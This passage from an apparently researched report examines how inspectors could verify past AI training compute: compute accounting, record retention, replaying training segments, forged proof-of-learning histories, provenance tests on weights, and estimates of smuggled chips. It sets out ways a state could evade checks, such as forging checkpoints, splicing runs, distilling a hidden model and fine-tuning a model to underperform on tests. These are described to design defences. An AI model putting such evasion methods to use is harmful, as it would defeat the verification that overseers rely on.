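The second term depends on the task, the chip's temperature and the number format, among other things. Nvidia's H100 chip, for example, performs about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The same measurements may therefore fit several histories, and Baker and colleagues give an example of how a state could exploit this. Suppose readings from one server fit either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and readings from another fit either 200 of A or 100 of B. The state could declare 100 of each job when it really did 200 of each. Inspectors could reject any account in which each server did the job it was worse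 at, since an honest operator would normally have swapped the jobs.

The most detailed version compares power use over time with the pattern expected from each declared task. Inspectors could apply it to the past only if someone had recorded power use in that much detail. Even then, a state might be able to design a secret task that produces the same pattern.

### Idle time leaves no tails

Compute accounting lacks a check that inspectors had for South Africa's uranium-235 balance. Uranium-235 missing from the product might still have been in the tails, which inspectors could measure again with better instruments.

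A chip that sits idle for a month, or runs at 40 percent of its peak speed, leaves no stock of unused operations to measure. The difference between what a cluster could have done and what it did exists only in records, so better instruments will not recover it if those records are lost or false. Inspectors can measure how fast declared code runs on a chip today, but they can't measure whether the chip was running that code on a particular night last year.

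A cheating state could lie about a secret training run in two obvious ways. It could claim that the chips were idle, as the operators at Valindaba could have claimed that the plant had broken down. Electricity records are good for detecting this lie, because busy chips use much more power than idle ones. The state could instead admit that the chips were busy but lie about the task. Electricity records would be consistent with that lie, so inspectors would need evidence of the work the state claims the chips did.

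A state could disguise a forbidden training run as a failed experiment, because developers often start a run, dislike the results and abandon it. Erben and colleagues would exclude such discarded branches from a model's training compute, and usually also the computing that produces artificial training data. That may be sensible for estimating what one model can do, but a balance has to include everything the chips did. Otherwise, a state could hide a forbidden run in a category that nobody counts.

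Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for counting nearly everything, including discarded branches and any "teacher" model whose answers helped to train the final one. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose reported direct development cost of under $6 million left out the cost of a more powerful model that DeepSeek had used as a teacher. They would exempt work done purely to reduce risks to society, if the developer can justify it. A reconstruction should include even that work, because it also used chip time.

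### What the surviving records could show

Developers and data centres already produce several kinds of record that inspectors could use.

| Record | What it could show | How a state could falsify it | What might expose this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler log | Which task had which chips, and when | Rename or delete a task | Power use, other logs, staff |
| Chip telemetry | How hard each chip was working | Edit the readings or copy old ones | Meters outside the chips |
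| Power meter readings | When the chips were busy | Use hidden cables or an unmetered generator | Cooling equipment and heat |
| Cloud bills | Who rented the chips, and for how long | Invent a customer | The customer's own accounts |
| Experiment logs | The settings, progress and result of each run | Present a secret run as a failed one | Checkpoints, replaying part of the run |

None of these would be enough alone. A state that trained for two hours every night could say that its chips were answering questions from the public, and its power readings would fit that story well enough. But it would also need a false task in the scheduler log for every night, telemetry that looked like the work of answering questions, and customers who sent the questions, with bills or records of their own. Baker and colleagues suggest that large customers could keep their own logs of the data they send to an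 AI model and hand them over when asked. Such logs would be especially useful because the suspected state would not control all of them.

Financial records provide a further check. Casper and colleagues want separate thresholds for cost and compute so that each can guard against errors or fraud in the other. A developer that pays another company to run a model may not know how many operations this took, but the invoice is easy to audit. A state that has hidden a training run from its computing records may have forgotten to hide the spending on electricity and staff in its accounts.

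How long these records last depends mostly on who needs them. Companies generally keep bills for years because tax authorities and auditors may ask for them. Researchers use experiment logs to plan the next model, so many logs probably survive as long as the project does. An operator has much less reason to keep detailed telemetry once a task has finished and nobody is looking for a fault, so the best evidence of what happened hour by hour is likely to disappear first.

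Cost is a poor reason to delete this data. If each of the 100,000 chips reported ten four-byte readings every second, a year of readings would take up about 126 terabytes. That would fit on 63 of the $90 drives, for less than $6,000 before backups.

Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators accept averages, since a cluster of this size has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes and the logs of individual chips would be unwieldy. Averages are reasonable for routine reporting, but an average for the whole run would hide the two hours a night. The operator should therefore keep the detailed logs even if it normally sends in only a summary.

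Records of what users asked a model are more sensitive than telemetry, and some AI companies let customers choose to have none of their data stored. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping such data for only a short time, perhaps days, particularly if checks find no discrepancies. This works if the checks are sound. In the case of the two rival states, the checks found no discrepancies for two years because the chips could give false reports, and the data would have been deleted before anyone found out.

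Their proposal to keep random samples is a better compromise. The operator gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each piece of data, the inspectors choose some of the fingerprints without seeing the contents, and the operator stores only the matching data. Even keeping everything would be cheap. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing data for a month costs on the order of 0.01 percent as much as processing it with a large model. At their prices, two years of storage would cost about half a percent as much. Privacy is the serious objection to keeping the data.

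### What the law requires developers to keep

The AI Act is the clearest example of a legal duty to document training. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Every provider of such a model must draw up technical documentation that includes the computing resources used, the training time, the design of the model and its training process, and the known or estimated energy consumption. If a model reaches 10²⁵ operations, or the provider expects it to, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and supply evidence. The Commission can request further documents and information.

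This would give inspectors most of what they need for the two formulas. Erben and colleagues recommend that providers also keep details of the cluster used in each phase, the measured utilisation, and the method and assumptions behind each estimate. Casper and colleagues similarly call for an itemised report that an auditor could check, with reasons for every estimate and exemption.

But the Act asks for documentation of a finished model, which is very different from a record of what a data centre did all year. The documentation consists mostly of totals and descriptions, so a company could comply and still delete its hourly logs. The duties also apply to companies that offer models in the European Union, so a state that trained a model in secret and never released it would have no such file.

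The United States briefly had a rule that came closer to an inventory of chips. Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations a second, which is exactly the peak of the 100,000 chips in the example. It also required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers training highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

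The compute threshold determines which training runs leave an official record. Anthropic described 10²⁶ operations as a starting point for regulation when it supported SB 53, a California law on AI safety. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026 because the higher figure can miss capable models. Kaplan's disclosure supports the change, since a rule based only on 10²⁶ would have missed most of the year's Claude models. An agreement between states would still need its own rule, which would have to cover the use of the chips as well as the finished models.

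### Letting inspectors read the records

Companies normally keep training compute secret from competitors, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's figure had a competitive downside. The records that inspectors would want are far more revealing. A rival could learn from an experiment log which ideas worked and which were a waste of money.

A recent voluntary assessment shows how much this can limit what an outsider reports. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the research organisation METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access but could remove non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether its findings depended significantly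 on the removed material.

This is much better than no access, because readers know where the gaps are. They still have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see. A rival state probably wouldn't place that trust in an assessor it had not helped to choose.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access to systems and data similar to that of its internal risk teams. It also gives a snapshot of how the company divides its computing among uses. Such figures could help a later investigation, because a company can't quietly revise a breakdown it has already published.

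For agreements between rivals, Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors read meters and logs at the data centre under the owner's supervision, as IAEA inspectors do at nuclear plants. The owner could open a random sample of the inspectors' devices to check that they contain nothing unauthorised. An employee could also use a supervised computer, whose screen neither side's representative can see, to check the parts of a declaration that concern their own work. The inspectors would take away only a digital fingerprint, to confirm that the employee had checked the same declaration the inspectors had received.

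Computers could do some of the checking without showing the records to anyone. Confidential Computing is a chip feature meant to let an agreed program examine encrypted data and release only the result, such as whether the declared tasks account for enough chip hours. But it relies on the chip's security, so the two states could not safely use it on the hardware that had just failed. They would need what Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides can physically secure. If the results were ambiguous, the inspectors could ask for more detailed output and, as a last resort, for permission to read the code themselves.

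## Tests of whether a model came from the declared training run

Suppose one of the two rival states declares that it trained a model from scratch in 45 days on 16,000 chips, and its scheduler logs and electricity bills are consistent with this. Inspectors could still test the account against the model itself, much as the IAEA tested North Korea's account against plutonium dust, whose americium content showed when the operators had last purified it.

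A model's weights are numbers in a file and don't decay, so nothing in a model shows whether training ended last week or two years ago. But weights do carry other traces of their history. Training begins by setting the weights to random numbers. The computer then reads a small batch of data, adjusts each weight so that the model would predict that batch slightly better, and moves on to the next batch. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the finished weights depend on the random starting numbers, the data and the order in which the model read it.

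### Rerunning part of the training

To make a replay possible, the developer has to keep several things besides the finished model. These are checkpoints saved at regular intervals, the training code and settings, the data in the order the model read it, and the random seeds, the short numbers from which the computer generates its "random" choices. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calls this collection a training transcript.

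The developer then calculates a digital fingerprint of the transcript, called a hash, and publishes it. The hash commits the developer to one version of the transcript without revealing the contents.

Later, the inspectors choose segments of the run at random, each running from one checkpoint to the next. The developer hands over the checkpoint and data for each chosen segment, and the inspectors check that they match the hash. They load the checkpoint, run the declared code on the declared data, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. If the developer invented the segment, the two should differ.

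If a fraction f of the segments is false and the inspectors choose k of them independently, the chance that they pick at least one false segment is:

chance of catching = 1 − (1 − f)^k

| Share of segments that is false | 10 checked | 50 checked | 100 checked | 300 checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 65 percent | 99.5 percent | over 99.9 percent | over 99.9 percent |
| 5 percent | 40 percent | 92 percent | 99.4 percent | over 99.9 percent |
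| 1 percent | 10 percent | 39 percent | 63 percent | 95 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 1 percent | 5 percent | 10 percent | 26 percent |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the length of the run. Checking 300 segments takes 3 percent of the original computing if the run is divided into 10,000 segments, but 30 percent if it is divided into 1,000, so developers should save checkpoints often. Ten thousand copies of the weights of Llama 3.1 405B would fill about 4,000 of the $90 drives, at a cost of some $365,000. An exact replay also requires the running averages that most training methods keep for each weight, and storing them could triple that cost.

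The formula holds only if rerunning a false segment always exposes it. If a rerun exposes it only half the time, the inspectors need about twice as many checks. A bigger problem is that a cheat may need only one false segment. If a state trains a forbidden model and joins it to the history of a permitted one at a single point, checking 300 of 10,000 segments at random has a 3 percent chance of including the join.

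### Forged histories

Replay began as a way to settle who had trained a stolen model. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) reasoned that a thief would have the finished weights but no checkpoints from training. They argued that faking a believable series of checkpoints would take at least as much computing as training the model. To save effort, inspectors would rerun only the segments in which the weights had changed most, since a forger would probably have to make large jumps between some checkpoints.

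Other researchers soon found forgeries that took less computation. A rerun rarely reproduces a checkpoint exactly, so inspectors have to accept any result within some tolerance. A forger can invent a starting point and place false checkpoints along a straight line from it to the stolen weights, with each step smaller than the tolerance. The forger then alters the training data so that training on it barely changes the weights. When inspectors rerun a segment, the weights stay almost where they were, close enough to the next false checkpoint to pass.

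Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed that this attack worked only under loose rules, such as letting the weights differ by 10 percent after 100 steps. But they also built attacks that worked under stricter rules, using a fraction of the computation. They found that a forger who knows the inspectors' selection rule can get them to check segments of the forger's choice. Random selection avoids that weakness, but it is bad at finding a single join. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can design a provably secure version of the test without a better theory of how training works.

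A state is a more difficult opponent than a thief because it can adapt the real transcript of its forbidden run, and it may be willing to use more computing on the forgery than it used on the training. Shavit designed a scheme for this case. At random moments, each chip would record a hash of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would visit a sample of chips and ask the state for a transcript that leads to each recorded hash. The state would then have to account for the weights its chips had held, not only the ones it chose to present.

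Shavit calculates that if a state has 100,000 chips, inspecting about 770 of them a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a forbidden run of 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end. This assumes that each chip records a hash every ten days on average. Larger runs occupy more chips, so catching them takes fewer inspections.

For the two rival states, the recorded hashes would be no more reliable than the signed reports if they depended on the same broken chips. Shavit expects such attacks and wants inspectors to also examine the sampled chips for physical tampering. If the attack left marks, this might let inspectors rely on some of the record.

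Shavit also deals with a simpler lie, in which the state presents the weights of a finished, forbidden model as the random starting weights of a short, legal run. Shavit would require developers to generate their starting weights from a short seed with a public program, so that inspectors could regenerate them.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, took this further by calculating the seed from hashes of the training data. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one character in a document would change both. A forger can therefore no longer adjust a few documents to fit existing checkpoints.

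They also found a cheap test for every checkpoint. A model predicts text it has just read slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and the advantage fades as training goes on:

memorisation = average error on unseen text − error on the training text

If a checkpoint came at the end of segment 7, memorisation of that segment's data should jump at that point. Testing 1 percent of the data this way takes about 1.3 percent of the computing used in the original training. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, in 18 segments and simulated four kinds of forgery.

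| Forgery | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Splicing two training runs together | A jump in the weights, and no memory of the data from before the splice |
| Inventing checkpoints between two real ones | No memorisation of the data declared for them |
| Training on extra, undeclared data | An unusually large change in the weights, confirmed by rerunning the segment |
| Skipping some of the declared data | Weak memorisation of part of the segment |

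The memorisation pattern also appeared in the Pythia models, a family of openly documented language models, and grew clearer with size up to the largest model tested, which had 1 billion parameters. That is encouraging, but Llama 3.1 405B is about 400 times larger. The experiments also tested only forgeries the researchers had thought of themselves, so they don't give an error rate against a state that has spent years looking for others. Baker and colleagues still list as an open problem how to detect code and data built to fool a partial rerun.

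Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. This is tolerable for an agreement that limits training compute, because training on that data takes little compute. A more serious gap is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. Developers now rely heavily on this kind of training, but its data doesn't exist until the model produces it, so nobody can calculate a seed from it in advance.

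### What a commitment fixes

A hash shows that a transcript hasn't changed since the developer published the hash, but not that the transcript was true. A state could publish the hash of an invented transcript, or publish hashes of accurate transcripts for every permitted run and nothing for the forbidden one. It could also publish hashes for several versions of the same run and later reveal whichever version suits it best. Inspectors should therefore keep a list of all published hashes and require the state to reveal or explain the transcript behind each one.

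A commitment is stronger evidence the earlier the developer makes it. A developer that commits to its data and settings before training can't tailor them to checkpoints that don't exist yet. If it also commits to each checkpoint when saving it, it has only minutes to forge the next one, whereas a developer that commits only after the run has ended could have spent as long as it wanted on a forgery.

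The two states made no such commitments. But developers routinely save checkpoints during large runs, so some transcripts have probably survived, and inspectors could rerun segments of them today. A good match would help an honest state. It could confirm, for example, that a long run was as inefficient as the state says, which would settle part of the dispute over utilisation in compute accounting. A match would be weaker evidence if the state had set out to forge the transcript and had two years to prepare.

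A few commitments may exist by luck, just as South Africa's logbooks survived by luck. If a developer released a model's weights to the public, thousands of people outside the state's control downloaded copies that the developer can't alter. A backup held by a foreign cloud company would serve the same purpose.

### The same training on different chips

Inspectors need a tolerance because computers round after each addition, so adding three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer (*Verde*, 2025). A chip splits a large sum among thousands of parallel calculations, and different chips split and round it differently. In one example from *Hawkeye* (2026), the same operation gives 0 on Nvidia's L40S chip and 0.0020 on its A100. These differences accumulate over many training steps until two runs that both follow the declared procedure end with different weights.

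A more exact rerun would allow a smaller tolerance, which would make forgery harder. *Verde* presents a library of common operations that carries out every calculation in the same order on any hardware. Another proposal, which *Hawkeye* attributes to Srivastava and colleagues, rounds the intermediate results so that small errors disappear before they build up. Both methods have to be used during the original run, so they can't help with the past two years. For those years, inspectors would have to imitate the arithmetic of the original chips, which is the problem *Hawkeye* addresses.

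According to MIRI's summary, a 2026 paper by Naci Cankaya found that most of the apparent randomness in inference (running a finished model) came from differences in how developers arrange their hardware and software. Once those details were known, Cankaya could reproduce the outputs exactly, even without identical hardware. Training is harder to reproduce because every step builds on the one before, so any mismatch carries forward. But the result suggests that developers should record the exact setup of each run, which costs almost nothing.

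Inspectors would also need a trusted cluster for the reruns. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls computers that both sides trust "a tall order". A cluster of 1,000 of the chips from the earlier examples could rerun 300 of 10,000 segments of a 10²⁶-operation run, about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, in about three months at 40 percent utilisation. To reduce the computation on the trusted cluster, Choi and colleagues suggest that inspectors pick a long segment, the developer reruns it on its own chips while saving checkpoints more often, and the inspectors check only a few of the shorter pieces between checkpoints.

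### Cryptographic proofs of training

In principle, inspectors could use a zero-knowledge proof to check a training run without rerunning any of it. Such a proof shows that a computation was done correctly and reveals nothing else about the data behind it. A developer could prove that running the declared code on a committed set of data produces a committed set of weights. Anyone could check the proof quickly, without seeing the weights or trusting a chip.

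The difficulty is that a proof takes much longer to produce than the computation it covers. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that VeriML, an early system, took 16.7 seconds to prove a computation that took 1.5 seconds by itself, on a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The overhead is far worse for language models. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on a model with 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes on a data-centre chip, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. In this case, fine-tuning changed only a small add-on and left the original weights fixed.

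If a proof takes 1,000 times as much computation as the training, proving a 60-day run on the same chips would take about 164 years. Training from scratch changes all the weights, so proving it would probably take even longer. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) estimates that restricting the proof to a small add-on cuts the work by a factor of ten for typical parts of a language model. Its system takes 17 to 31 seconds per step, and a laptop can check the final proof in under a fifth of a second. That may be fast enough for a company to show a customer how it adapted a model, but not for reconstructing a frontier training run.

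Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider proofs of full training impractical at this scale. In their method, the developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some test texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts them. Proving the main operations takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proving time doesn't depend on how long training took, because the proof doesn't cover training.

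This could help a state prove that its model performs well, but arms inspectors usually worry that a state is understating what it has. A state that exceeded the limit would want its model to look weak, and could fine-tune the model to do badly on tests before committing to it. The state could then prove that a powerful model got a poor result.

Developers can produce proofs after the fact if they still have the data and checkpoints, so a much more efficient method might one day work for old runs. But the provers that Xia and colleagues measured first convert a model's numbers to integers or a similar format, so their calculations would not exactly match a past run that used ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Even a perfect proof would show only that the declared data leads to the declared weights, not when the training happened or what else the chips did.

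### Traces in the finished weights

Some tests need only the finished models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that look for traces of the random numbers a model starts with before training. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small components called hidden units, which can swap places, along with their connections, without affecting what the model does. The random starting numbers determine the order of the units, and fine-tuning normally doesn't change it.

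The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If one model descends from the other, unit 1 should usually pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If the models began from different random numbers, the pairs should look shuffled. The result is a p-value, the probability that two unrelated models would show at least this much agreement.

Zhu and colleagues applied this test to 21 models of the same design, each with about 7 billion parameters. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all of them. One of the models, Llemma, had trained on another 750 billion tokens since separating from its ancestor, more than a third as many as the ancestor had trained on. To check for false alarms, they trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and the test correctly treated them as unrelated.

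Someone trying to cheat can defeat this version by shuffling the model's units. Zhu and colleagues built a more robust version, which compares two sets of connections that must be shuffled together for the model to keep working. They could still identify related models with it after retraining individual layers from scratch, but unlike the earlier version, it does not give an exact p-value.

Such tests could reveal that one of the two rival states had falsely declared related models as separately trained. Suppose a state says that it trained models A and B separately, each within the limit, but a test shows that they are related. B might be a fine-tuned version of A, or both might descend from a larger model that the state never declared. The test can't distinguish these cases, but it would prove the declaration wrong and give inspectors a reason to ask for more. This is the closest equivalent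 to North Korea's mismatched plutonium and waste, where the material that the state had shown inspectors suggested that it had more.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use the order of the data instead. A palimpsest is a parchment that someone has scraped and written on again, so that the old text shows faintly through the new. Models likewise remember recent training text best, but earlier text leaves a trace. The test takes a sample of the training documents and calculates:

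test result = rank correlation between (how well the model predicts each document) and (the document's place in the training order)

If the developer shuffled the documents at random, an unrelated model should show no correlation. The correlations in related models were typically only 0.001 to 0.1, but they were clear with enough documents. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of openly documented models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and the p-value was at most one in 100 million in all but six cases. The test also works through an ordinary question-and-answer interface, so inspectors wouldn't need the weights.

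The test has already contradicted one developer's documentation. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, which researchers often use to study training, was documented as having been trained on a deduplicated version of its dataset. The test indicated, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, that it had been trained on the version with duplicates. This was presumably a clerical mistake, but the test could expose a deliberately false declaration in the same way.

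Kuditipudi and colleagues assume that the tester knows the true training order, but in an inspection the suspected state would supply it. A dishonest state could take any documents, measure how well its model predicts each one, and sort them by the result to produce a convincing correlation. The test is therefore strong evidence only if the state committed to the order beforehand, or if the order follows from the data, as in Choi and colleagues' scheme. The test of descent avoids this problem because it requires no account of the training from the state.

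### Deletion, copying and distillation

All of these methods test the history that a state gives for a model it has declared, so they address the correctness of the declaration far better than its completeness. Shavit similarly notes that companies that publish hashes of their transcripts would not thereby prove that they hadn't trained other models.

If a developer has deleted its checkpoints, the training run can't be replayed. The developer may have been hiding something or may only have wanted the disk space. An agreement could remove this ambiguity by requiring developers to keep checkpoints for a set number of years, so that missing checkpoints would themselves be a violation. Deleting a forbidden model is also weak evidence of good behaviour, because the state may have kept a copy. The tests can't detect a hidden copy, since all copies are identical and contain no record of how many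 others exist.

A model's origin can remain detectable after extensive fine-tuning. Llemma's origin was still obvious after 750 billion tokens of further training. In one of Kuditipudi and colleagues' experiments, the order of the data in a model's first pass was still detectable after another 2.3 trillion tokens. The fine-tuned models that best escaped detection by their test had become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

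Distillation would hide a forbidden model much better. The state trains a new model, the student, on text generated by the forbidden one. The student starts from its own random initial weights, so Zhu and colleagues count it as independent of the forbidden model. It would also pass an honest replay, because the state really did train it on the declared data in the declared order and lied only about where the data came from.

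Inspectors could ask the state to name the source of all artificial training text. If the state names a declared model, inspectors can run that model on the same prompts and check whether it produces the same text. Cankaya's work on exact reproduction should make this check easier. If the state instead claims that people wrote the text, inspectors would need to find those people or their employer. If a forbidden model has no declared relatives and its output was not used to train any declared model, these tests cannot detect it, and inspectors have to look for the chips that trained it.

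## Chips, power and people: finding computing that was never declared

A state that wanted to hide a training run would do best to use chips it had never declared. The logs, power readings and checkpoints at its declared data centres could then be genuine and contain no trace of the run. To find it, inspectors would need evidence from outside the state's files, as they did with Libya's purchases. They could get it from chip makers and sellers, customs offices, satellite images, electricity suppliers and people who worked on the project.

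### Rebuilding the chip count

MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because many data centres don't train AI and the chip supply chain has a few bottlenecks that are easier to secure. An inventory would start with factory output and follow the chips through sales, customs, resale and scrap:

chips that should be present = chips made or imported − chips exported − chips scrapped

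Inspectors would then compare the result with a physical count. Nvidia tried something like this in late 2025 with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 of them since 2023. Nvidia found about 86,000, which left 50,000 unaccounted for. Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it didn't say how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

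Outsiders can't tell from this whether any chips are missing. Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed and had a commercial interest in the answer, so an independent inspector would have been more convincing. The inspector would also need serial numbers, because an owner could truck the same servers from a warehouse inspected in October to another inspected in December. Checking serial numbers against the factory's list would expose this, as long as nobody could easily change the numbers on the chips.

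A dishonest owner could also claim that missing chips had been scrapped. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI and computing, estimates that an Nvidia chip typically lasts three to six years. If a fifth of a state's 100,000 chips wore out each year, the state could claim that 20,000 missing chips had failed and gone to a recycler. Together, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about five months. An agreement should therefore require owners to keep dead chips until inspectors have read their serial numbers.

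One inspection soon after delivery is not enough either. The Decoder reports allegations that dealers removed servers from "phantom data centers", took them through customs under false pretences and reassembled them in China. If so, an inspector who visited before the removal would have found every chip in place. Nvidia said it had no evidence of such sites.

### How well outsiders know the chip stock

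The best public figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, by dividing each chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers by that of an Nvidia H100. For Nvidia, the basic calculation is:

chips sold = revenue from a chip model ÷ average price

Nvidia reports its total revenue from AI computing every quarter, but Epoch AI has to estimate the prices and often how the revenue divides between chip models. It estimates that Nvidia sold 422,000 H100 and H200 chips in the last quarter of 2023, with a 90 percent range of 356,000 to 501,000. Most ranges in Epoch AI's database are wider, with the top about twice the bottom. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

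These estimates are good enough for studying the industry but not for finding a hidden stock. Suppose outsiders estimate that a state has between 700,000 and 1.4 million chips, and inspectors count 900,000. The count falls within that range, but the state could own 1.2 million chips and have hidden 300,000. The database also counts chips that buyers may not yet have installed, and doesn't subtract retired ones.

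Bookkeeping mistakes can be large too. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from an "Other" category in its ownership figures, which had inflated the total by around a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent.

Suppliers could remove most of this uncertainty by giving inspectors their sales records. This works when the supplier is outside the country being inspected. But Huawei makes its chips in China, so inspectors counting China's chips would depend on Chinese factories for those records, much as inspectors in Iran depended on access to Iranian workshops. Epoch AI's figures help little here, because it has no revenue model for Huawei and warns readers not to take its ranges too literally.

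Customs records show where chips went after the sale. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 percent of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes. Smugglers can distort such figures by mislabelling shipments. In June 2026, Malaysian officials at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers declared as "computer components" that contained advanced AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The senders of another shipment had described its servers as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

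Comparing two countries' records of the same trade can expose goods that were falsely labelled in one of them. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* makes this comparison for servers. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Exporters had good reason to mislead Malaysian officials but less reason to mislead Chinese ones, because selling these chips is legal inside China. Some of the gap may come from differences in how the countries classify goods or record transit trade. The method would also fail if the importing state falsified its own statistics, as it might under an AI agreement.

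Searching for chips by name finds far fewer. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, less than 0.5% of the gap in the trade statistics. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the total, because it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned.

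### Estimating the smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Attempts to count the chips that reached China despite the restrictions are the closest existing work to measuring an undeclared stock of computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's computing capacity and 3 percent of the world's.

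Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. In the first, it added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced this number, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, and allowed for smuggling that nobody had noticed. In simplified form:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

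If 150,000 of the alleged chips really reached China, a number chosen only for illustration, the total depends heavily on the detection rate:

| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1,500,000 |
| 25 percent | 600,000 |
| 50 percent | 300,000 |
| 80 percent | about 190,000 |

Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10 to 80 percent, with 25 percent as the middle value. Nobody has measured the rate for AI chips, so Epoch AI drew partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its full calculation gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

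The second method multiplies the number of sellers in the Chinese market by the chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, most handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The sellers' side of the model uses data from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. It called this data patchy and probably unreliable, since two sellers might, for example, have advertised the same chips.

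The similar results of the two methods are not independent confirmation, because both methods used some of the same news reports. Epoch AI also combined them by averaging random draws from each, which made the final range narrower than either. That would be fair if the two sets of errors were independent, but they probably aren't. The newsletter ChinaTalk published another estimate, 452,000, but it started from the CNAS figure for 2024.

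Prosecutions are a better but incomplete test. Two cases, Megaspeed and one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro, account for almost nine-tenths of the 282,000 alleged chips. US prosecutors accuse the Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China, although prosecutors seem to believe that at least half of the total went there. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that courts had not yet ruled on most of the allegations. The plea deal in a smaller case, against Hao Global, covers only 1,776 H100s.

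News since April could lower or raise estimates of how many chips were smuggled. If Nvidia really did find the missing Megaspeed chips, the alleged total falls by about two-fifths, though Epoch AI had already allowed for the possibility that Megaspeed smuggled none. But Grunewald cites a report in The Information that a single broker helped move about 240,000 restricted chips into China, some of which may be Megaspeed's.

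Evidence of a shipment is useful for a reconstruction even if investigators find it years too late to stop the shipment. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat offender once can reveal all their earlier deals. Similarly, members of the Khan network told the IAEA in 2007 about dealings with Libya from the 1980s.

### Chips in another country

A state can also train a model without bringing any chips home. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models in data centres there and take the models back to China, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2025). An inspector could count every chip in China correctly and still miss this training. Renting chips abroad in this way is generally legal under US export rules if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company is headquartered in China. Grunewald estimates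 that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad together make up almost half of the computing available to China.

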